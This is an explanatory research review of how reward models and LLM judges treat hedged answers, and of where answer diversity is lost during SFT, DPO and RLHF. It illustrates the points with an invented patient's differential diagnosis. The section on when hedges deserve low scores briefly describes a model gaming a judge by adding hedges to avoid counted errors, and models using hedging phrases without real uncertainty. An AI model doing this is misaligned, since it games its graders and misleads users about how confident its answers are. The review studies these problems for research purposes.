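The bias persists in more recent reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested the DeBERTa-based reward model that Zhou and colleagues had used and four newer ones, including Skywork-Llama-8B, which led a major leaderboard at the time. They hedged answers by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before a single answer. They measured how much less often a reward model picked the correct answer over a wrong one when the correct answer was hedged. They also compared hedged and plain versions of the same wrong answer, where the hedged version should score higher.

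| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged (points) | How often a hedged wrong answer beats the same answer stated plainly, across four test sets |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 9.4 | 27% to 39% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | 2% to 10% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 3% to 24% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 6% to 63% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 1% to 10% |

Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 points. The older model lost less, but its accuracy was often close to chance, so it had less to lose. The comparison between wrong answers avoids that problem, and in that comparison the newer models mostly look worse than the old one. The exception is AllenAI-Llama-8B, which usually scored the hedged version higher on one of the four test sets. On school mathematics, the leaderboard's top model ranked a hedged correct answer above a plainly stated wrong one only 26.5% of the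 time.

Fein and colleagues reduced the bias with a simple correction. They averaged the reward model's internal activations over hedged answers, subtracted the average over plain ones, and removed the resulting direction from the activations before the model computed its score. This brought every model's loss to within four points of zero, and average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%. They didn't train a language model with the corrected scores, so the effect on a model's wording is unknown. It is also not public whether the reward models behind commercial assistants have the bias or a correction for it.

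Language models that act as judges have also penalized hedged answers. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) gave five of them a question, a reference answer and a response to mark as correct or incorrect. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of one set of correct answers in plain form, but 73.7% after the researchers added expressions of uncertainty. For the smallest Llama 3 model, the figure fell from 95.0% to 47.8%. GPT-4 Turbo, however, accepted slightly more of the hedged answers.

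In a separate comparison without a reference answer, a Llama 3 judge preferred GPT-4o's responses to those of the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo 58.6% of the time. Adding weakeners to GPT-4o's responses cut that to 22.8%. These judges are now old, and the larger ones were generally more consistent, so current models may well do better.

Human annotators with the same reference answers did much better on the marking task. They were right 87.3% of the time on plain responses and 87.0% on hedged ones. This shows that people can ignore a hedge when they know the right answer. But raters who produce preference data often don't know it, and they may reasonably take a hedge as a sign that the answer is unreliable. A rater comparing two responses about the invented patient would have no reference answer, even if that rater were the best doctor.

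### Why a list might do better than a hedge

These tests only used hedges attached to a single answer. A rater who reads "pneumonia or tuberculosis" learns of another possible disease, which "pneumonia, but I'm not sure" doesn't provide. A list may also please raters who disagree with each other, since it can include the diagnosis each of them favors.

Some evidence suggests that the format itself helps. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite responses to exaggerate one feature at a time, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Reward models and language-model judges picked the version with list formatting 89.5% of the time. People who judged a sample of the same pairs picked lists about as often as the reward models did. In ordinary preference data, where responses also differ in other ways, annotators picked the structured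 response in 65.5% of the pairs where only one response was structured.

Reward models also favored vague answers (those that make many broad claims instead of a few specific ones) much more than people did. A response that names six conditions and says little about any of them might therefore score well without being useful to a doctor.

The lists in that study don't show how a differential diagnosis would score, though. One example lists better heart health, stronger bones and improved mood as benefits of exercise. All three can be true at once, so each makes the answer more complete. But only one condition on the invented patient's list can be true, so a rater could see that list as indecisive and the exercise list as thorough.

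A list also doesn't reliably score higher for being longer. Fein and colleagues had a model rewrite correct mathematics solutions to be more than twice as long. The old reward model then picked them over wrong answers much more often, but all four newer ones did so less often, by about 8 to 25 points. The newer models' developers had used training data curated to remove the preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

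### When a hedge deserves a low score

Some hedging is evasive, and raters are right to mark it down. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) points out that people hedge to be polite, or to protect their credibility in case they turn out to be wrong. A model can learn to use the same phrases without being uncertain about anything in particular.

Hedges from recent models do carry some information, but not much. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, yet 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge at all. Some of the questions left out a detail needed to tell what they referred to. Of the 471 answers that models attempted to such questions, only 27 first mentioned the gap or stated what the model was assuming. Stating an assumption is close to naming an alternative, because it shows the reader where the answer could go wrong. The models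 rarely did it. (Benchmarks that grade answers only as right or wrong may also discourage it.)

Another reason for developers to penalize hedges is that models can use them to game a judge. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, rewards descriptions with fewer errors. A model could avoid errors by writing "possibly red" or "red or orange" about a car that is plainly red. The judge's instructions therefore treat such phrases as errors when the image is clear and allow them when it is ambiguous. This rule is also good for diagnosis, if the judge can tell which cases are ambiguous.

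The method then adds a cruder penalty. A program counts hedging phrases, allows one per 90 words, and multiplies the reward by about 0.905 for each one above the limit. It counts "A or B" as well as "possibly", so it penalizes a named alternative as much as a vague hedge, and it doesn't check whether the image is ambiguous.

This does little harm in describing images, where the picture usually shows which answer is right. In diagnosis it would penalize good answers, by an amount that depends on their wording. A 100-word response to the invented patient that calls the cause "possibly pneumonia, perhaps tuberculosis, maybe an embolism" has two phrases too many and would lose 18% of its reward. A response of the same length that gives pneumonia 50%, tuberculosis 30% and embolism 20%, without any of the listed phrases, would lose nothing.

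## Where in post-training diversity is lost

The formulas show why maximizing a reward should make a model's answers more alike, but not how much of the loss in real models happens at that stage. Measuring this requires comparing versions of one model saved at different points in training. Many people initially blamed RLHF, partly because of a mistaken belief about how OpenAI had trained one model.

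### The first suspect

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a blog post from the AI safety company Conjecture, described the behavior of text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. When asked "are bugs real?", the model gave almost the same reply every time, that there is no one answer to this question, often with more than 99% probability on the next token. The model had lost diversity across samples, and it treated a settled question as open.

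When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, GPT-3's base model spread its choices fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly preferred 97. Raters are unlikely to have rewarded 97 in particular, so the narrowing seems to have spread beyond what the training targeted.

The post's author blamed RLHF but later added a correction, because several credible sources had said that OpenAI did not use RLHF on text-davinci-002. According to Conjecture's follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples. That is SFT, but human preferences could still influence the model because the examples were chosen by their ratings.

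The follow-up also tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. The preference for 97 was gone on the original prompt. Across four prompts, the base model's numbers were not consistently more varied than the tuned models' numbers. The follow-up argued that RLHF should preserve variety better than SFT because it usually has a KL penalty and SFT doesn't. At common settings, however, that penalty is weak. The follow-up's author later acknowledged that OpenAI's report on GPT-4 contained an example of RLHF making a model's predictions more concentrated.

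These tests measured the spread of probability over a single token. A commenter objected that stories can differ in almost every word and still all end at a wedding party, as one early RLHF model's stories did, and suggested comparing whole texts by meaning. The follow-up's author had already tried that and given up, because the method gave large distances between similar texts. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) later measured next-token predictions and whole outputs separately, and found that SFT and reward-based training affected the two differently.

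### What the measures count

Later studies mostly use four measures of variety. Suppose a model gives these three responses to the invented patient:

1. The likeliest cause is pneumonia.
2. Pneumonia would best explain these symptoms.
3. The likeliest cause is tuberculosis.

A doctor would treat the first two as the same answer and the third as a different one.

N-gram variety counts distinct words and short sequences of words. Together, responses 1 and 2 contain ten different words out of eleven, while responses 1 and 3 contain six out of ten. By this measure, responses 1 and 2, which agree, are more varied than responses 1 and 3, which disagree.

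Embedding distance is meant to capture meaning. An embedding model converts each response into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts about similar things have vectors pointing in similar directions. The distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when the texts are unrelated. Responses 1 and 2 should be close together, but response 3 may also be nearby, since all three are about the cause of the same illness.

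The logical diversity score comes from a classifier that predicts whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. It is 0 if all the responses imply one another, 1 if they are neutral on average, and above 1 if contradictions outweigh implications. Logical diversity is the only one of the four measures that directly checks whether responses 1 and 3 can both be true.

The Vendi score turns similarities into an effective number of different outputs:

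$$VS = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

Here the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the table of pairwise similarities, divided by the number of outputs. If ten responses all mean the same thing, the score is 1. If five name pneumonia, three tuberculosis and two embolism, and responses naming different conditions have zero similarity, the score is 2.8, which is below 3 because the shares are uneven. If responses naming different conditions instead have a similarity of 0.7, the score falls to 1.8, even though the model names each condition as often as before.

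### Supervised fine-tuning against RLHF

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) ran an early controlled comparison of SFT and RLHF in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarize Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with RLHF, and drew 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. The RLHF model's summaries of a given post were much less diverse than the SFT model's, both in wording and as measured by embedding distance. The two models' summaries did not differ meaningfully in logical diversity.

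They also took one summary from each of many posts and measured how varied those were. The RLHF model's summaries were again less varied, but the gap was much smaller. This suggests a slight drift towards one style, whatever the subject. Using the same reward model to pick the best of 16 SFT summaries did not reduce variety across posts in wording or embedding distance, so the reward model alone doesn't explain the drift.

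When Kirk and colleagues strengthened the KL penalty, which in theory should have preserved variety, the summaries of each post became less varied and performance dropped. Real training evidently doesn't follow the formula closely enough for developers to rely on the penalty to protect diversity.

The finding may not extend to general instructions, which are closer to advice than Reddit summaries are. Initial experiments on them found no meaningful difference in diversity between SFT and RLHF. Kirk and colleagues suspect that their measures failed to detect a difference because they suit short outputs better than long ones. Another possible explanation is that the SFT examples for this task came from text-davinci-003, itself an RLHF model, so the SFT model may already have copied any loss of diversity that RLHF had caused in that model.

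The study shows that RLHF can remove variety that remains after SFT, at least in summaries. It does not show how much variety SFT had already removed, because its diversity comparisons did not include the base model.

### Olmo 3, stage by stage

In April 2026, Karouzos and colleagues studied 13 saved versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. One was the base model. Six came from the Think line, which reasons before it answers, and the Instruct line, which answers directly. Each line had one version saved after SFT, one after DPO and one after RLVR. The other six, called RL-Zero, had gone straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

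The team drew 16 responses to each prompt across 15 tasks, usually with 500 prompts per task. The tasks covered summaries, code, mathematics, instructions, stories and contested questions. For the reasoning models, they measured only the final answers. They measured diversity mainly by embedding distance. The table gives each stage's average effect as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Stage | Think | Instruct |
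|---|---|---|
| SFT | −62% | −38% |
| DPO | −4% | −23% |
| RLVR | +4% | −5% |
| Kept at the end | 38% | 34% |

The RL-Zero models kept 93% of their diversity on average, but they had also learned much less. On school mathematics problems, their first answers were right 50% to 61% of the time, compared with 93% for the final Think model and 80% for the final Instruct model.

The Think and Instruct lines used the same methods in the same order, so Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between them to the data. The 2.3 million SFT examples for Think came from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The examples for Instruct came from a wider range of sources, including several versions of GPT.

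The Instruct line's SFT stage started from the Think model after SFT, not from the base model, which the table doesn't show. Diversity fell from 100% in the base model to 38% after the first round of SFT, rose to 62% after the second, then fell to 39% after DPO and finally to 34%. Because one round of SFT reduced diversity and the other partly restored it, this is good evidence that the effect of SFT depends on its examples. It isn't a clean test of the number of teachers, because retraining a model that has already lost diversity may work differently from training a base model.

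When DPO began in the Think line, only 38% of the original diversity was left. DPO removed 4% of the original diversity, or about a tenth of what remained. In the Instruct line, it removed more than a third of what remained. Because the Think model had already lost most of its diversity, its small loss from DPO is weak evidence of what DPO would do to a more varied model.

After post-training, answers were more similar in meaning but not in wording. Average embedding distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in Think and 0.11 in Instruct, and the Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. N-gram variety was stable or rose. In story writing, it rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Think, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Part of that rise may come from better writing, because the measure pools the words of all 16 stories and so goes up when a model stops repeating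 itself within a story. Still, a reader who saw two of these stories might notice the different wording and miss how similar the stories were.

The team also tested whether reasoning before answering narrowed the answers, by making the Think models skip their reasoning. On most tasks, diversity recovered little or not at all, which supports their view that the narrowing is mainly in the trained model itself. They report no recovery on any task, but in their own figures, embedding distance for summaries of Reddit posts doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. Those summaries also got much worse, beating the reference summary 12.5% of the time instead of 38%, so some of the regained variety was probably error.

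### Wrong answers removed, or right ones

Karouzos and colleagues compared the loss of diversity among all responses with the loss among only the correct ones, across six tasks. The larger the share of the loss that remains among correct responses, the less of it came from removing errors.

| Task | Share of the loss that remains among correct responses |
|---|---|
| Instructions with checkable constraints | 83% |
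| Mathematics (three test sets) | 57% to 64% |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | under 10% |

These percentages are best read as a rough ordering. A simple calculation from the team's published averages gives about 65% for MBPP instead of 38%. The comparison also requires at least two correct responses to a problem. The base model produced correct code for HumanEval only 18% of the time, so its correct responses probably came mostly from the easier problems, where there may be fewer ways to succeed. That would make the narrowing look smaller than it was.

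Narrowing among correct responses can still be harmless, because two derivations of the same number give the same answer, and most people asking would need only one. The team also reports how often at least one of the 16 responses is right, which is a more direct test of whether answers were lost. As the models became less varied, this rate stayed at about 95% on school mathematics and rose on geometry problems, from 50% in the base model to 63% in Instruct and 60% in Think.

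TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, is different:

| Version | At least one true answer in 16 responses |
|---|---|
| Base model | 28.5% |
| Instruct after SFT, DPO, RLVR | 24.0%, 20.8%, 19.6% |
| Think after SFT, DPO, RLVR | 21.5%, 13.8%, 19.3% |

Here the final models produced a true answer to fewer questions than the base model did, even with 16 attempts. In the Think line, DPO reduced the share of questions with a true answer slightly more than SFT did (7.7 points against 7.0), although SFT caused by far the larger fall in embedding distance. So the stage that makes responses most alike isn't necessarily the one that loses the most right answers. Accuracy on a single attempt was 10% or lower for nearly every model, which suggests that marking was strict and that some acceptable responses may have been marked wrong. The pattern still deserves more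 attention than it has received, because the share of questions with a true answer comes closer to measuring the loss of a correct alternative than any of the diversity scores do.

### How much of the blame belongs to preference tuning

In the Olmo 3 Think line, nearly all the loss of diversity came at SFT. In the Instruct line, DPO removed a lot, but the largest single drop over the model's training still came at the first round of SFT. Preference tuning is therefore not always the main cause. How much it contributes depends on how much variety is left when it starts, and Kirk and colleagues' summarization data also fit this pattern.

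A comparison by stage can also miss preference tuning that happened elsewhere. Much of the SFT data for Olmo 3 came from other assistants, which had already been through post-training. If preference tuning taught a teacher model to answer "pneumonia" and stop, a student trained on its responses will learn to do the same during SFT, and a comparison of the student's stages will make the loss appear to come from SFT itself. Selecting examples for text-davinci-002 by their ratings could have had a similar effect. Separating the effect of SFT from that of inherited preferences would require training the same base model on two equally broad sets of examples, one written by people and the other by preference-tuned models. None of these studies did that.

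The results also come from a single family of 7-billion-parameter models. Its preference tuning used DPO on pairs largely from automated sources, and its final reinforcement learning stage had no KL penalty. If a company starts with varied examples written by experts and then runs many rounds of RLHF, most of the loss of diversity could happen during preference tuning.

### Too uniform or too diverse

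A fall in diversity is a problem only if it leaves the model less diverse than it should be. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, from September 2026, defines the right amount of diversity as that of a target population. It divides the model's collision probability, which is the probability that two independent responses to the same question are identical, by the target population's. A ratio above 1 means the model is too repetitive, and a ratio below 1 means it is too diverse.

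For the invented patient, the target is 50% pneumonia, 30% tuberculosis and 20% embolism. Two independent draws from this target match with probability 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2², or 0.38. A model that gives these diagnoses 91%, 7% and 2% of the time has a collision probability of 0.83, which is 2.2 times the target's. A model that names each condition a third of the time has a ratio of 0.88, so it is slightly too diverse, and it names embolism 33% of the time instead of 20%.

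The researchers tested four small instruction-tuned models. On questions from three large social surveys, three of the four repeated themselves more than human respondents agreed with one another, with median ratios from 1.6 to 2.9. On programming problems, the starting ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, on both sides of the human level. SFT on enough human responses moved the ratios towards 1 from both directions.

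This shows that SFT doesn't always cause collapse. They also prove that the gap between the two collision probabilities can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the target distribution to the model's, so a model that imitates the target closely enough must have nearly the target's diversity. The examples have to come from the right target, though, because a model that perfectly imitates two narrow teachers will be as narrow as they are. For diagnosis, suitable data might be many doctors' independent opinions on each case, which cost far more than one model-written response per question.

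The ratio also doesn't depend on which answer gets which share. A model that gives embolism 50%, tuberculosis 30% and pneumonia 20% has a perfect ratio of 1 but would mislead most patients.

### Sameness across models

Someone who doubts an assistant's diagnosis might ask a different company's assistant, but that helps less if the models all give the same answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests and reported that each model repeated itself heavily and that different models gave strikingly similar responses, including long identical passages. In its best-known example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and the responses appeared to form two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

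Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalyzed responses from 43 of the original models. They found one dominant metaphor, the river, in 90% of responses, and many rare ones, such as weaving, which appeared in only 3%. In a new test with 15 newer models, the river's share was 80.5%. The models do converge, but the rare alternatives still appear without special prompting.

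Schaeffer and colleagues object more generally to how the original study judged similarity. It treated an embedding similarity of 0.8 as a sign of convergence, and compared its results with pairs of responses to unrelated requests, where the median was about 0.11. Any two sensible responses to the same request will be more similar than that. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared responses that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, the median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61% of all same-request pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Some convergence therefore remains after the correction, but much less than the first comparison suggested.

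The same problem affects the Olmo 3 figures. If different diagnoses had a similarity of 0.7, a model that named the invented patient's three conditions in exactly the right proportions would have a Vendi score of 1.8, the same as the average for the final Olmo 3 models. The two studies used different embedding models, so their numbers aren't directly comparable, but a low score doesn't prove that only one answer is left. Comparisons between training stages are safer, because any general similarity among responses to the same prompt affects every stage.

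Nobody knows how varied people's answers to these requests would be. Human writers might also favor the river, one of the oldest metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues collected human responses in a small pilot but left them out because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

Their data also includes a count of alternatives within single answers, which is rare. Of the newer models' 750 responses about time, 132 offered a menu of several metaphors, and five of the 15 models wrote most of these menus. The effective number of metaphors was 6.2 with the menus included and 1.9 without them. Of the 37 different metaphors, 26 appeared only in menus. The models that wrote menus therefore included rare alternatives in single answers, where someone who asks only once can see them.

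### The tasks closest to advice

Most of this evidence comes from summaries, code, mathematics, stories and metaphors. Three of the 15 tasks in the Olmo 3 study are closer to advice, and the largest loss of diversity does not come at the same stage in all three. The figures are for the Instruct line and are again percentages of the base model's diversity.

| Task | Lost at SFT | Lost at DPO |
|---|---|---|
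| PRISM (contested topics and values) | 65% | 11% |
| WildBench (difficult requests from real users) | 61% | 2% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 8% | 48% |

On PRISM, the final Think model's responses pointed in nearly the same direction, but their logical diversity score stayed above 1, at 1.04, which means the classifier found slightly more contradiction than agreement between them. Karouzos and colleagues can't tell whether the model was expressing different views or being inconsistent. The Instruct model scored 0.95, down from the base model's 1.09. An automated judge preferred the final models' responses to the base model's more than 90% of the time on this task, so the users who lost variety also got much better individual responses.

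The one-sided training experiments by Dierking and colleagues are closer still to advice, since their questions describe everyday decisions with two reasonable courses of action. SFT on three models, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama 3.1 all made the favored side dominant, even when a model had originally leaned the other way. The effect carried over to decisions about work and family, which were not in the training data, and to open-ended answers, although training had used only multiple-choice questions. A bias in a narrow set of examples can therefore change the advice a model gives on other subjects, whichever method the developers use. The experiments don't measure how much each method narrows the answers of commercial assistants.

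None of these studies gave models incomplete findings, as in diagnosis, and checked which explanations disappeared at each stage. Researchers could run that experiment on the published versions of Olmo 3, using a few hundred cases for which doctors have agreed on lists of plausible conditions.

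## Whether prompting or resampling brings the alternatives back

A model that always answers "pneumonia" may still name tuberculosis when a user asks what else the illness could be. But training could also make the alternative hard to get however the user words the request. The difference matters to users because they can change their questions but can't retrain the model.

### Temperature and repeated sampling

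The simplest remedy is to raise the sampling temperature. A temperature of $T$ raises each possible next token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results, so values above 1 make rare tokens more likely. Suppose that each diagnosis is a single token and that tuning has turned the invented patient's 50/30/20 into 91/7/2. A temperature of 2 gives 70/20/10, which is much closer to the original. If tuning has instead left pneumonia with 99.6%, a temperature of 2 only lowers it to 94%, and getting back to 50/30/20 would take a temperature of 11.

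Some real collapses are even more severe. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to choose among options with stated probabilities. When the probabilities were 50/30/20, the same as the invented patient's, 200 calls returned the three options 98%, 2% and 1% of the time. With some other stated probabilities, the model's first choice was more than a million times as probable as its second. Restoring a 70/30 split would then take a temperature of about 17, but the maximum setting was 2. Even at that maximum, the second choice would appear only about once in 1,100 responses.

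High temperatures also produce nonsense, because they affect every token of a response, not just the one that names the disease. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 models and found that a few valid continuations held most of the probability, while the other valid ones were scattered among invalid ones far down the ranking. Raising the temperature therefore moves much of the probability to invalid text. The usual safeguard, discarding low-ranked tokens, also discards many valid ones. When the researchers required 80% of the kept tokens to be valid, only a small share of the valid continuations remained, and larger models did not reliably do better. Some models, such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, don't let users change the temperature at all when the model reasons before answering.

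Moderate increases in temperature can still help with diagnosis. Le Bronnec and Yokota (2026), in *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage*, tested four open models on five tasks, one of which used 302 published case conferences from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model made five attempts at a case, listing up to seven diagnoses each time, and its coverage was the share of a human-written differential that the five attempts found together. Across the five tasks, raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.2 improved coverage in 38 of 40 comparisons but lowered the quality of a single attempt in 25 of those 38. The higher temperature therefore helps someone who reads all five attempts but may leave someone who reads only one worse off.

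Repeated sampling without raising the temperature works only if a reasonable share of responses still include the alternative. If 7% of responses name tuberculosis, a set of ten will include it about half the time. If only 0.4% do, it takes about 173 responses to have the same chance.

Telling the model to avoid its earlier answers reduced coverage on the diagnosis cases by 7.9% on average and helped in only one of eight configurations. Part of that drop may come from the scoring, which gave no credit for plausible diagnoses missing from the reference list. But excluding the most common answer can also lead the model to repeat a different one. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of calls, and when they ruled out 42, it answered 37 in 52%.

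### Asking for the distribution

GPT-4o matched a target distribution far more closely when Jang and colleagues asked it to describe the distribution in one response than when they asked it to draw one answer per call. They measured error as the share of probability that would have to move to match the target. Across five targets, the average error was 0.03 for descriptions and between 0.43 and 0.52 for eight prompts that asked for single draws. The comparison favors descriptions because the prompt stated the probabilities and the model only had to repeat them.

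Their test on 100 questions from Pew opinion surveys is more informative, because there the model had to supply the probabilities. Having GPT-4o answer as each of 100 simulated respondents gave an error of 0.46, while asking it once for the percentages gave 0.22. Even on the 25 questions where its percentages were least accurate, asking for them was more accurate than simulating respondents. An error of 0.22 is still large, equal to the difference between 50/30/20 and 72/18/10 for the invented patient.

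Zhang and colleagues, who trace collapse partly to raters' taste for familiar text, turned this kind of request into a general method called verbalized sampling. It works in three steps:

1. The prompt asks for several possible responses, usually five, each with a probability.
2. The model writes all of them in one reply, so each new item follows the ones already on the page.
3. The user reads the whole list, or a program picks one item from it, either at random or according to the stated probabilities. To get more, the user repeats the request or asks for five more.

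A version for the invented patient might read:

> A patient has fever, chest pain and a bloody cough. List five conditions that could explain these findings. Give the probability that each is the cause, and put any remaining probability under "something else".

A variant of the published prompt asks only for responses with a probability below 10%. That is useful for generating unusual stories, but here it would exclude pneumonia, tuberculosis and embolism.

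Asking for a distribution can work because a collapsed model still gives different replies to different requests. Asked for one diagnosis, it gives its most probable reply, "pneumonia". Asked for a distribution, it gives its most probable list, which includes tuberculosis. Resampling the first question draws repeatedly from probabilities already concentrated on pneumonia, and no draw depends on the others. In a list, the model has already written "pneumonia" when it reaches the second item, so it has to name something else to follow the instruction.

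Zhang and colleagues also argue that a model's most probable list approximates the frequencies it learned in pretraining. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states with probabilities, the averages over ten trials closely matched how often the states appear in a large collection of web text. If the same holds for diagnosis, the alternatives should appear in the list, but their probabilities may be unreliable because text overrepresents rare diseases.

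### What verbalized sampling recovers

Zhang and colleagues found that verbalized sampling made poems, stories and jokes 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from direct requests. Larger models gained more than smaller ones. With verbalized sampling, models also gave more of the correct answers to 40 questions that had at least 20 each, such as naming a US state, and nearly all their answers were still correct.

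Their most relevant experiment for preference tuning used saved versions of Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. It measured variety as the average embedding distance between poems, which was 45.4% for the base model. With direct requests, the score was 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. With verbalized sampling, it stayed at about 30% throughout. So DPO roughly halved the variety the model showed when asked directly, but took away little of the variety it could produce with verbalized sampling. The result covers only poems from one model family, and nobody has repeated the experiment with explanations for a set of findings.

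Prompting probably doesn't recover all the lost alternatives, though. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) describes a method that puts some of a model's pretrained layers back into the tuned model. The method increased the diversity of answers to open-ended questions even when every model already used the verbalized sampling prompt, and the answers remained accurate.

Later tests cast doubt on whether the probabilities add much. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with asking for all the answers. With up to 100 answers per question, GPT-4o covered 87% of the correct ones with probabilities and 93% without them. A small Llama model did slightly better with probabilities (94% against 92%).

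Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gacha Decoding*, found that a plain request for a list often beat every earlier method they tried, on newer models that included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They suggest that their results differ from the original ones because they tuned the length of the lists and generated up to 512 responses per request, while earlier work had used about 8 to 32. In the original study, people rated the variety of pairs of outputs from 1 to 4. For jokes, direct requests scored 1.83, plain lists 2.93 and lists with probabilities 3.01, so most of the improvement there also came from the plain list. For stories, the plain list scored almost the same as direct requests, but adding probabilities helped.

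A user who only wants to know what else an illness could be therefore doesn't need to ask for probabilities. Probabilities become useful when the alternatives call for different actions, but then their accuracy has to be tested separately.

Geng and colleagues extend listing to a series of decisions. For each decision, such as a story's setting, the model lists the options, and an outside random number determines which one is used, with equal chances, before the model lists options for the next. In open-ended chat with Claude Opus 4.8, this produced as much variety from about 55 responses as plain lists did from 256. The method suits stories, but in diagnosis it would hide the other options from the patient.

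### Training that makes one side harder to reach

In all of these tests, a suitable prompt could still bring back the alternatives. Dierking and colleagues tested whether enough one-sided training could change that. They trained a separate copy of each model towards each side of six cultural values, then tested each copy on questions it had not seen. One of their questions was whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open.

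They measured three things. The default is the side the model picks when the prompt names no preference. Steerability is the share of questions on which the model can answer from either side when told to. Recognition uses nearly the same prompt, but asks the model which of two answers fits the stated side, and a question counts only if the model is right for both sides. The table shows averages for Llama 3.1.

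| Measure | Before training | After SFT | After further training on recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows instructions towards both sides | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognizes both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |

The model's default answers all took one side, and by this test, even an explicit instruction to follow the stated principle without exception almost never brought back the other.

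DPO made GPT-4.1 mini's default answers almost entirely one-sided at every penalty strength, but its effect on steerability depended heavily on the penalty. With $\beta$ at 2, steerability stayed above 80%, so a model with an almost entirely one-sided default can still give the other side when asked. With $\beta$ at 0.05, which is within the usual range, steerability fell below 25%.

RLHF on Llama 3.1 also reduced steerability. The default moved further toward the trained side as the penalty weakened, from 57% at $\beta = 0.1$ to 91% at $\beta = 0.01$. The team also trained reward models on mixed preferences. When 75% of the labels favored one side, the default under the weakest penalty reached 93%, about the same as with unanimous labels (92%). When 55% did, it reached 70%. The reward models trained on the 75% split scored the majority's side higher on nearly all questions, including most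 of those where the training label favored the minority, so the policy received an almost unanimous signal.

The multiple-choice results exaggerate how much the models lost. When Llama 3.1 answered in its own words, a judge rated how well it followed instructions towards the untrained side on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral. The average fell from 6.28 to 5.12 after SFT, so the model still leaned towards the requested side, although these same models almost never picked both sides when given two options. In free text, steerability under RLHF also fell with longer training but not with weaker penalties. The least steerable models had some of the strongest penalties, which makes it harder to attribute the loss to reward pressure itself.

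### Failure to recognize, or refusal

A model that doesn't follow an instruction to take the other side may not recognize which answer fits the instruction, or it may recognize that answer and give a different one. Dierking and colleagues found that recognition also failed on most questions where steering failed. Refusal accounted for only a small share of the failures.

The researchers then trained the collapsed Llama models only on recognition questions for both sides. A few updates restored both recognition and steerability to above 90%, while the default mostly stayed where SFT had put it. This is encouraging because a developer could keep a chosen default and still let users reach other views. But the repair was uneven across the twelve runs. The default fell to 35% in one run, and only 21% of the free-text answers were usable in another. The researchers also point out that the recognition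 and steering prompts are worded alike, so the model may have relearned how to handle that kind of prompt in general.

It is also doubtful that the models no longer understood the opposing view. A model that chose its trained answer regardless of the question would score zero on both tests, even if it understood both sides. The quick repair and the free-text answers fit that explanation better than they fit lost knowledge.

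A smaller replication used survey questions on which liberal and conservative Americans disagree. SFT again made the default answers one-sided. Steerability fell from 46% to 31% but recognition rose from 13% to 33%, so the two measures don't always decline together.

### Training towards a chosen mix

Recognition training leaves the default one-sided. To change the default itself, Dierking and colleagues propose stance-distribution matching, in which the developer specifies how often each view should appear. The objective is the usual reward and KL penalty, minus a second penalty of strength $\lambda$ for departing from the target mix $q$. If $p$ is the mix at the ordinary RLHF optimum, the new optimum is

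$$p^*(s) \propto p(s)^{1-a}\, q(s)^{a}, \qquad a = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \beta}$$

for each view $s$. The relative probabilities of responses that express the same view don't change, so the model can still learn to prefer a clear statement of a view to a muddled one. For the invented patient, ordinary RLHF gave 91/7/2 at $\beta = 0.1$. With a target of 50/30/20, the new optimum is about 76/17/7 when $\lambda$ is 0.1 and 55/28/17 when $\lambda$ is 1.

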